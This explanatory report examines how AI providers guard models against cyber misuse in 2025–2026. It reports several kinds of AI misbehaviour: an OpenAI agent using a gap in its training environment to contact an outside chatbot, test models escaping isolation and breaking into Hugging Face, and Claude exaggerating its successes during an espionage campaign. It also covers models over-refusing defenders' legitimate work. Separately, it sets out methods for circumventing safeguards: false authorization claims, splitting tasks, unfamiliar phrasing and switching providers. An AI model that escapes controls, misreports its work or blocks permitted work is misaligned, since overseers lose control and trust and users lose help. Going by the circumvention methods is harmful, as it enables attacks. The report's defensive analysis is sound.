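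Anthropic uses much the same mixture of classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring for Fable 5. Its published list is far more specific about what a filter should block, while OpenAI explains more about what happens after an answer has passed the filter. Both companies accept that classifiers will miss things.

Later review can prevent more harm when it is faster. 日本時事新聞 gives timings from an incident on 20 September 2026, when one of OpenAI's own agents used a gap in its training environment to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. The timings are only a rough guide to how quickly a company would stop a customer's misuse, because this was misbehaviour by a model in training and involved no customer. A response that slow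 could still interrupt a 15-hour automated intrusion, like the median run in AISI's hardened test network, but it would come too late to stop a user from getting an exploit within minutes of asking.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which offers vetted security customers more capability, also comes with added monitoring and sends more frequent check-ins to OpenAI when a request involves high-risk behaviour, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

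### How often models refuse defenders

Researchers at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, measured refusals of real defensive work in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. They studied 2,390 single-question conversations from the April 2025 college cyber defence competition, where student teams faced professional attackers. They tested three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B.

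The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused most often, at 19.5%, followed by GPT-4o at 10.2% and Llama at 6.6%. Refusal rates varied more between tasks than between models.

| Defensive task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

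Hardening is an odd task to come first, since it is about the least threatening one on the list. The way the researchers counted refusals may partly explain this. They searched each answer for set phrases and recorded a refusal if any of them appeared. The phrases included apologies and warnings such as "could be used for" and "potentially malicious". An answer that fully explained a piece of malware or a risky setting could easily contain one of those warnings and be counted as a refusal.

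The researchers checked their method by reading 200 answers themselves. They judged 35% to be refusals, while the automatic count put the figure at 50%, and the two methods agreed on 80% of answers. Those figures imply that the automatic count was wrong about roughly 35 of the 100 answers it labelled refusals and missed about five refusals among the other 100. The researchers call their refusal rates upper bounds. That is plausible for tasks where helpful answers often contain warnings, but less certain for the overall rate, because nearly nine in ten answers count as helpful, and even a small share of missed refusals among them adds up.

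Wording made a clear difference. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained any of 11 words typical of attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. They also refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization or the competition, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed these mentions and retried the tasks, the rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be chance, since a model may answer the same question differently when asked again and the researchers report no comparison with unchanged requests.

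The study's most striking result is that the models refused half of the requests that combined an attack word with a claim of authorization. It is also the weakest result, because the published percentages imply that only about ten conversations contained both, of which the models refused roughly five.

The researchers also trained simple programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. Each program's score was its chance of ranking a refused request above an answered one, so guessing would score 0.5. A program that used only attack words and claims of authorization scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical summary of each request's meaning scored 0.827. The models apparently reacted more to a general resemblance to harmful requests than to specific forbidden words. Refusals also clustered. On average, the models refused 32.7% of the ten requests most similar to a refused one,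 compared with 12.3% of the ten most similar to an answered one, so a defender who meets one refusal should expect more on the same job.

Some refusals in the study are ones a developer would want to keep. One student asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application in a network, to train competitors. The purpose was legitimate, but under Anthropic's scheme the request would be high-risk dual use, which Fable 5 should block. The researchers also describe comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score but report no result, so the study doesn't show how much the refusals mattered.

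They worry most about automated defenders. A person can rephrase a refused request or do the work by hand, but a program that meets a refusal halfway through cleaning up an intrusion may fail, and may even wrongly report that it has finished. Anthropic hands blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which should help if that weaker model can do the job.

None of the three models in the study had Fable 5's enlarged safety margin. The study is good evidence that models can refuse many legitimate defenders, but its percentages don't apply to 2026 classifiers.

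### Hugging Face's investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' cyber capabilities with reduced safeguards, and they got past the controls that should have isolated them. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse its logs with leading hosted models. This meant sending them large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. Hugging Face concluded that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

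Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) mentions one unnamed American model, while *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Claude Opus and Fable. If Fable 5 was among them, it failed by Anthropic's own standard, which lists log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering as benign uses that the classifiers are not meant to block. The failure is understandable, because a log from a real intrusion is full of the material that classifiers are trained to block.

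Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The team used it to reconstruct the timeline, trace which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The team says it did "in hours what would usually take days".

The guardrails obstructed the response, but only to a limited extent, it seems. They kept Hugging Face from using its first choice of tool for the investigation, and presumably delayed the work until it switched. Hugging Face says the problem arose when it began analyzing the logs, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* attributes the detection to the company's own monitoring. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) and Fortune, however, both credit GLM-5.2 with helping to detect the attack, which could suggest that refusals endangered detection too.

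Constellation Research's *Hugging Face defends agentic AI attack with Z.ai's GLM 5.2* quotes the company as saying that running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, on its own systems. A hosted provider can monitor how its model is used only if it receives such material, and some victims of an intrusion will not want to send it to anyone, even if the provider's classifiers are lenient.

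Hugging Face complained that its attacker "was bound by no usage policy". That was true, but the case is a poor guide to ordinary crime because the attacker was a model under test at OpenAI, and no criminal could have rented it in that state. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises defenders not to assume that their response tools will accept real attack material, and that advice applies more widely. A team can test its tools for this before an incident.

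### The "safety penalty"

*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Cisco's security research arm, Talos, generalizes from the Hugging Face case. Most security teams can't afford to build and run a leading model, so they rent one. When it refuses to take apart a piece of malware, an analyst has to do the work by hand, and during an intrusion there may be no time for that. Attackers avoid this problem because they can choose an open-weight model with few restrictions or remove the refusals from another. Bianco calls the defender's disadvantage the safety penalty. He thinks it was worth accepting when hosted models were far ahead, but argues that open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning while the guardrails on hosted models have tightened.

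His remedy is "operational sovereignty", meaning that the security team has the final say over what its AI will do. He says a team should record how often its models refuse, and either keep a fallback that will do the work or use a model that doesn't refuse.

Cisco has a commercial interest in this argument because its Talos unit sells incident response services and stands to gain when security teams doubt the tools they rent from AI companies. Bianco also slightly overstates the Hugging Face case. He writes that the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response, but Hugging Face said the model helped it match the attacker's speed.

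Like Rescorla's case against guardrails, the argument depends on how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. If the lag is small, defenders, like attackers, can switch to an open-weight model when refused and lose little beyond the inconvenience of switching. If it is large, a refusal hurts defenders more, but the guardrails also hold more back from attackers. Bianco's best point is therefore about preparation. Hugging Face could change models in the middle of an intrusion because hosting models is its business. A hospital or town council could not, but it could arrange a fallback in advance, perhaps through a hosting company, which would be much cheaper than running a model itself.

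Anthropic addressed the same complaint before Bianco's article, in its explanation of the safety margin. The company acknowledges that the margin blocks legitimate work, but defends this as necessary for releasing Fable 5 to the public at all. That tradeoff is reasonable for a programmer who needs a security answer once a month, but it is less useful to an incident responder, whose job consists of the kind of requests that are blocked.

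OpenAI puts more weight on treating defenders differently from the public. In December 2025 it said that developers could not rely on any single kind of safeguard, such as restricting knowledge or vetting users, and needed a combination that "balances risk and empowers users" (Security Boulevard, *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk*, 2025). In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described a brief "defender's window" and called for giving defenders advanced AI before attackers have similar capabilities. OpenAI has responded to the problem of refusals by offering verified users access to less restricted models. Some researchers say the limits on this defender tier still leave them behind attackers who use open-weight models with their safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA.

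Better numbers would narrow this dispute. The Scale AI researchers want safety evaluations to count refusals of authorised work alongside harmful answers, and to measure how those refusals affect the work. For Fable 5, Anthropic could start by publishing how often the classifiers block each activity on its benign list.

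## How safeguards on hosted models are circumvented

Guardrails respond to what a user writes, so one that blocks a real incident responder may still let through a criminal who words the request differently. Attackers look for gaps between the text a guardrail checks and the harm its developer wants to prevent. They lie about having permission, split a harmful project into parts that look harmless, put requests in a form the guardrail does not recognise, or switch to another company's model. They often combine these methods, and a developer that has dealt with one can still have no defence against the others.

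### False claims of authorization

Guardrails that consider a user's stated purpose work only if users mostly tell the truth or if their lies can be detected. Because a model can't verify that a user is authorized, attackers have a strong incentive to claim falsely that they are.

Better training can't fix this, but a developer can unlock risky work only for users whose identity it has checked, and refuse it to everyone else, whatever reason they give. OpenAI describes this approach in the system card for GPT-5.6, which sets out the model's tests and safeguards. Anyone may use GPT-5.6 to study security, debug code, or look for flaws in a program while directing the search themselves. For users outside OpenAI's vetted programme, the filters are meant to block large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities and the linking of several exploits into one attack.

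Lying about having permission should therefore help an attacker less on GPT-5.6 than on a model that accepts users' claims without verification. The lie can still be useful, because anyone can use GPT-5.6 for work that a person directs step by step, and a patient attacker can do a lot of harm that way.

### Projects divided into harmless-looking parts

A filter that checks one request, or even one conversation, can only stop harm that is visible there. Most of the work in an intrusion is ordinary programming and system administration. If an attacker asks for it in pieces, each piece may look routine, and only the attacker knows their combined purpose.

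The defence is to judge an account by its behaviour over time. OpenAI sends accounts that reach a set risk level for automated and sometimes human review. Repeated attempts to chain exploits count against a user even if each attempt could have an innocent explanation. OpenAI may then watch the account more closely, filter it more strictly, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or close the account. The company calls this "a coarse tool" and accepts that it will catch some defenders.

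An attacker who divides a project also has to know how to break the attack into parts and reassemble them, and a novice lacks this knowledge. The method is therefore more useful to a skilled team that wants to work faster than to a beginner who needs the model to do the planning.

OpenAI argues that a jailbreak that works on only one request is of little use, because serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges. It reasons that if the attacker needed a new jailbreak at every turn, the model's work would suffer and the attacker's effort would rise exponentially.

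How far that is true depends on what happens after a block. Suppose a task takes n turns and each request has a chance q of getting through:

chance of finishing if one block ends the attempt = qⁿ

average number of requests if the attacker can retry = n / q

If a task takes 100 turns and each has a 90% chance of passing the filter, the chance that all of them pass on the first try is about one in 38,000. If the attacker can retry blocked requests, the task takes about 111 requests on average, only 11 more than without a filter. The chance of success falls exponentially with the number of turns only if blocks have consequences, such as a closed account. The 11 blocks would at least give a reviewer something to notice.

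A universal jailbreak works across many requests, so an attacker doesn't need to find a new trick for each one. OpenAI and most outside testers therefore focus more on universal jailbreaks than on single harmful answers.

### Requests in an unfamiliar form

Refusal training and classifiers both rely on examples, and their developers assume that new harmful requests will resemble those examples. But a large model can interpret far more phrasings of an idea than any collection of safety examples can cover, so a request can be intelligible to the model yet unlike anything in the guardrail's training examples. This gap is likely to be wider when the classifier is much smaller than the model it protects.

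Developers can attack their own models and add the attacks that succeed to the training examples, which fixes the weaknesses they find. They can also check at more than one point, for instance by reading the model's reasoning and answer as well as the request, because a harmful answer may be recognizable even when the request was disguised.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which monitor the numbers computed inside the model as it writes. If these suggest that the model is about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. This could help against unfamiliar wording, because the model has to interpret a request to answer it, and the request's meaning may be detectable in the model's internal activity even when it is hard to see in the text. OpenAI uses the classifiers on Sol and Terra, two of the three GPT-5.6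 models.

Extra checks add protection only if they miss different things. OpenAI tested its monitors on a deliberately difficult set of conversations and published the share they caught:

| Subject | From the prompt | From the answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If the two cyber checks failed independently, together they would miss about 5% of cases (25.1% of 20.2%) and catch 95%, but they caught 80.6%. Assuming that "overall" counts a conversation caught at either point, checking the prompt added less than one percentage point to checking the answer. The cyber checks seem to miss nearly the same conversations, while the biology checks' misses overlap less. One possible reason is dual use, because when a conversation could be legitimate security work, a second check may be no more conclusive than the first.

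OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so these percentages don't describe ordinary traffic. They also exclude the model's own refusals, which are another layer of protection. But customers and regulators can learn little from the number of layers around a model unless someone has also measured how often those layers fail together.

### Moving to a less guarded provider

If one provider refuses a request, the attacker can turn to an open-weight model or try another hosted one. The refusal therefore keeps a capability out of the attacker's reach only if no other available model is as good.

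Providers differ greatly in how well they guard their models. Xander Davies, whose team at AISI tries to break safeguards, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that the team needed about 30 minutes to break those on some providers' latest models and about five hours for others. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, found in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the cost of breaking leading models varied more than a hundredfold. They warn that attackers stopped by one model could "shop around" for another.

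No company can solve this alone. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for all leading developers, based on defences that some of them already use and have publicly described. The proposal seems reasonable, since companies with weaker safeguards would only have to match their competitors. But it would do nothing about open-weight models, and it would matter most for providers whose models are nearly as good at cyberattack as the best, because an attacker who has to use a much weaker model is already at a disadvantage.

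### How long experts need

AISI's specialists developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it drew prohibited content from the model on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model used tools. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify that the final set-up worked because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem.

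OpenAI also hired other outside testers, and says the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that they found and OpenAI verified. This is good evidence that the company can block a jailbreak once someone has reported it, but it doesn't show how long a skilled attacker would need to find a new one.

AISI had an easier task with GPT-5.6 because OpenAI gave its testers information that real attackers don't have. They could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact policy it applied, and see the classifiers' verdicts in real time. In every round of testing before OpenAI published the system card, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and the model appeared to keep its full ability on public tests of attack skills. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each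 jailbreak that AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

An outsider would probably need longer than AISI did to find a jailbreak, given how much AISI's testers could see. But thousands of outsiders can try at once, for months, and only one has to succeed if that person shares the jailbreak. Sharing it also makes OpenAI more likely to hear about it. The company says it has a rapid response team and continues to test after release, so a widely shared jailbreak may not last long.

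OpenAI ran a very large automated search of its own, using computing power equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of chip common in AI work. It tried the best universal jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can each take hundreds of actions:

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
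| Jailbreak, with blocking on, before new fixes | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking on, after new fixes | 0% |

The jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities, but the filters around the model stopped most of the attack even before OpenAI had responded to it. This is some of the best public evidence that filters can prevent misuse over a long task. The final success rate of zero is less impressive than it looks, because it is for one known attack after OpenAI had fixed the weakness it used. AISI's specialists broke the safeguards in every round, so even a search on this scale apparently missed weaknesses that a few skilled people could find.

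Safeguards have improved a good deal since early 2025, although the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) still broke every system it tested. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, says the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Davies describes a similar increase, from ten minutes for one model, using an attack that was already public, to more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

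Neither source says that this comparison concerned cyber, and it may well have concerned biology. In another of Davies's examples, his team needed about five hours to get a model to answer a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. If those other subjects included cyber, six hours for GPT-5.5 would mean that OpenAI has since raised its cyber safeguards to roughly the level of its biological ones. But the figures come from different models and tests, so they can't establish a trend for cyber.

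Davies attributes the improvement to money and effort, and doubts that smarter models contributed much. In a competition where people attacked many models, the more capable models were only slightly harder to break. Differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (an R² of 0.097). A company that stops investing in safeguards therefore shouldn't expect greater capability alone to protect its next model. Davies also expects attackers to keep improving, as his own team has done each time developers made progress.

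Resistance to jailbreaks can also fall from one model to the next. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator Zvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted the conditions under which the two models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". He says the adjustment only partly made up for the loss.

Such a loss matters more now that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, can reliably solve Zero Energy, AISI's hardened test network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports AISI's view that a real attacker would have to deal with safeguards and monitoring, gain entry to the network, and avoid or outpace its defenders. Mathur doubts that these barriers would stop an attack, and he may be right, but the test provides no evidence for or against this.

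### What a cheap search finds

A few hours of expert time is not a large obstacle for a state or an organised gang. Most people who might misuse a model have no access to experts, so it also matters what someone could find with known tricks and a small budget.

In a July 2026 FAR.AI test, Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 randomly chosen combinations of known jailbreak techniques on each model, along with 500 combinations that experts had helped put together. They called a combination universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

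| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attempts | From 500 expert-guided attempts | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found |

About one random attempt in 16 worked on Grok 4.5, and about one in 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. With expert guidance, more than three in four worked on Grok and nearly half on Gemini. The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. A beginner would first have to collect and adapt the techniques, but a sum this small would deter almost nobody.

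Only one of the five subjects was cyber, and a jailbreak that worked only for explosives would still count in these totals. The totals therefore indicate how well each company guards its model overall, but they are a poor guide to how easily someone could get help with a cyberattack. Vulnerability can differ greatly between subjects. Expert-guided testing found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so. This fits Davies's observation that developers strengthen safeguards for some subjects but not others.

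The experts mostly made better use of weaknesses that the random search had already revealed. Across the two vulnerable models and five subjects, the two methods ranked the weak spots almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93 (1 would be perfect agreement). This suggests that a cheap automated test can show developers where to put their effort. It also makes releasing a model that fails such a test harder to excuse.

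The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are a real achievement, but many attacks could still work. If 0.3% of the combinations in FAR.AI's pool worked, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of including none of them. The pool contains more than 100 million combinations, so the result can't rule out hundreds of thousands of working attacks. An attacker would have to search longer to find one. Timm and colleagues say that passing their test does not guarantee security.

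FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker watches how the model responds and changes the approach until something works. AISI's experts can work this way. With GPT-5.6, they could also see why the monitor had blocked them, and they had time to try again. FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks is therefore compatible with AISI's finding of one in every round, because FAR.AI measured resistance only to attempts fixed in advance.

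The difference is clearest for GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it with either method, although AISI had developed one in only six hours. OpenAI changed the safeguards between the two tests, which may explain part of the difference, but the kind of attack probably explains more.

The safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol will probably stop many people who rely on methods copied from others, but a determined team could probably still get past them.

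### Documented misuse

Real attackers have often needed less than a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, describes how a group it called GTG-1002 used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese state. The operators told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security company, and split the work into small tasks that looked routine. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people made a few important decisions. The model also exaggerated its successes and sometimes reported credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims.

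Some security researchers doubted this account. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces, such as network addresses or file signatures, that other defenders would need to look for the same intruder or confirm the account. It also had a commercial interest in presenting its model as powerful and its monitoring as effective. Outsiders cannot check the 80% to 90% figure, so it is weak evidence of how much the model could do alone. The claim that the guardrails failed is easier to believe because it reflects poorly on Anthropic.

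Anthropic says it detected the campaign in September 2025 and banned the accounts as it identified them. The checks on individual requests did not prevent the attack, and the later review of accounts interrupted it only after some break-ins had succeeded. A group with a state's resources could presumably open new accounts or switch models, so the bans may only have delayed the attack.

In a 2026 case, a much less capable attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. OALABS Research, a security research group, received a copy of his working directory from a hacked computer he had been using to launch attacks. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), written for the website Lawfare, summarises the group's findings. The attacker had carelessly edited his CV on the same computer, which gave the researchers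 his full name and location.

His requests were often vague, but OALABS found that Claude filled in much of what he did not know, from identifying possible vulnerabilities to writing exploit code and collecting data. He presented the work as an authorized test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request, insisted again that he had permission, and got what he wanted.

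As far as the files show, the guardrails in this case stopped nothing. They delayed him ten times, each for about as long as it takes to rewrite a message, which is a poor result against someone who did not try hard to hide what he was doing. Uren thinks the case shows how hard it is to distinguish criminal hacking from legitimate work without knowing the user's intent, and he warns against concluding that safeguards don't work. He is right that intent is hard to judge from a single request. The provider is harder to excuse, because it could see one account being used to attack company after company over hundreds of sessions, a pattern that account review is supposed to catch.

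Both models date from late 2025, and developers have tightened their rules since. Fable 5 is meant to block exploit development and penetration testing even when the user claims authorization. In its threat model for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says its safeguards should hinder, among others, moderately skilled individuals and small groups who attack many poorly protected targets. That is a fair description of this man. He would probably meet many more refusals with Fable 5 or GPT-5.6, though nobody has published a test that repeats his campaign with them.

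Uren argues that refusals would hardly matter, because such an attacker could now automate his work to the same degree with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local computer. This is plausible for simple attacks on badly maintained systems, but it is Uren's judgement, and he cites no test of it. The man in this case depended on the model for most of his thinking, so a somewhat weaker model might have hindered him more than it would an expert.

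Documented cases also give a biased picture of how well guardrails work, because they come from attackers who got far enough for someone to notice. Someone who gave up after a few refusals has no victims and leaves no server for researchers to examine. Developers could use their own logs to count how many users stop after a block and how many reword the request and continue.

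## Judging how serious a bypass is, and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

A jailbreak can give an attacker anything from a code review that a free tool would have produced to a working intrusion. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed over which of these a bypass of Claude Fable 5 more closely resembled. The industry had no agreed way to measure how serious a bypass was, and the model went offline for 19 days.

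### The suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Both use the same model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The safety of Fable 5, the public version, therefore depended on its safeguards. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

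Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, found a way past those safeguards. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, a simple change of wording was enough. The government then learned of Amazon's report. Anthropic doesn't say how, or whether Amazon had told Anthropic first.

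On Friday, 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and trained a new classifier to block the technique. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

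When Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined the order in June, the government had published neither its text nor the reasons for it. The public learned of the government's concern from Anthropic, which said that the order cited national security authorities and that officials were worried about reported ways of bypassing the safeguards.

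The order's origin is known only from media reports, which attributed it to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. If those reports are right, the legal basis was most likely the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company, in a private letter, that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but an order covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

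The secrecy encouraged some observers to speculate that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. Just Security reports this as speculation and notes that Commerce could end it by explaining what threat it saw and whether other companies' models posed the same threat.

### Whether the bypass justified it

Anthropic's main defence is that the bypass gave users nothing new. In its tests, many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight model, so anyone who had downloaded it could still get the same help while Fable 5 was offline.

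Anthropic was testing its own product, and it doesn't say how many attempts the other models needed or whether it told them where to look. Confirming a known flaw is much easier than discovering one. But Amazon and the government both took part in the review, and the government then lifted the controls, which it would have been less likely to do if the comparison were badly wrong.

Techzine agrees with Anthropic that the bypass was "minor" at most and considers the American response out of proportion, though it admits it knows very little about the specifics.

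The order is easier to defend given what officials could have known on 12 June. They had evidence that a simple technique got past the guardrails of a model that was extremely capable without them. Techzine also repeats a claim that Mythos had broken into classified systems for the National Security Agency within hours. If officials believed something like that, they may have worried less about the flaws described in Amazon's report than about harder ones that the same technique might get the model to find.

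But restricting the model by nationality was a poor way to deal with that risk. An American criminal could have kept using the bypass without breaching the order. The order stopped misuse by Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell who was American.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. But when the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it, and that model could also find the flaws in Amazon's report and write the same demonstration. For those flaws, the repair may have changed little about what a user could get. The repair would matter much more if the technique also worked on flaws that only Fable 5 could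 find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos-level models, but describes no attempt to use it on harder flaws.

### Minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far they get past the boundary its classifiers enforce. A minor jailbreak reaches requests inside the safety margin, which the classifiers block only as a precaution, and sometimes ambiguous requests beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic usually rates its severity low to moderate because the attacker can do little else with it. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

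As of 30 June, Anthropic considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 minor and knew of no universal one. Whether "minor" is the right label in Amazon's case is open to dispute. Anthropic's list of blocked activities includes exploit development among the high-risk uses, and by that standard a bypass that produced exploit code looks narrow and harmful. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) calls it an alleged "narrow cyber jailbreak". Anthropic regards the same output as routine defensive work, and programmers do write such demonstrations to check that a repair holds. Whether the bypass was minor depends on whether one judges it by the kind of output or by how much the output adds to what an attacker already has.

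"Universal" is vague as well, because Anthropic doesn't say how many behaviours a jailbreak must unlock to qualify. FAR.AI's threshold of more than 75% success in one subject is easier for outsiders to test.

These categories also don't account for how much skill a jailbreak takes or how many people know about it. A narrow jailbreak that has spread across the internet could do more damage than a universal one known only to a single careful researcher.

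### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Security teams already score ordinary software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which helps them decide what to patch first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need something similar because nobody will ever eliminate them entirely. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft that it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft rates a jailbreak from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), using four axes:

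- **Capability gain (G)** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, requires output at the level of a domain expert, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused. If only some of the output works and an expert has to pick it out, the score falls.
- **Breadth (B)** is how many targets, tasks or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
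- **Ease of weaponization (W)** is how little work separates knowing the technique from having a working attack.
- **Discoverability (D)** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using AI models. A jailbreak could help elite hackers a great deal and still require a rare talent for prompting.

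The calculation is short:

total = 0 if G = 0; otherwise G + B + W + D

Anthropic converts the total into a level and intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Addition suits a scale of that kind. If each point stood for multiplying the risk by some number k, adding the scores would multiply the four factors together:

k^(G+B+W+D) = k^G × k^B × k^W × k^D

On this reading, zero capability gain needs its own rule because k⁰ is 1, not 0. Without the rule, a jailbreak that unlocked nothing new could still score points for being effortless and widely known.

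The assessor may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has produced something severe in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; the developer has no quick way to block the technique; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with others that are still unfixed. For the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms the severity.

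### Scoring Log4Shell and the Amazon finding

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. It was in Log4j, a logging component used in a huge number of Java programs, and it let outsiders run their own code on affected servers.

Suppose someone had jailbroken an AI model that month and used it to find Log4Shell, when no other tool or model could. The capability gain would have been large. If the technique found only this one flaw, it would score 0 for breadth, which would limit the total score. But Anthropic treats a new critical flaw in widely used software as one reason to raise the final level.

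Now suppose someone uses a jailbreak to get the same answer from a model today. Every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model gives the same answer in both cases, but it is less useful to attackers today because they can get it elsewhere.

Amazon's finding is harder to score. The table shows two ratings on Anthropic's axes, both based on the published facts. One is the rating most favourable to the company, and the other is one a sceptic might give.

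| Axis | Favourable to Anthropic | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, since weaker models could do the same work | Above zero, if the technique would also unlock flaws that weaker models miss |
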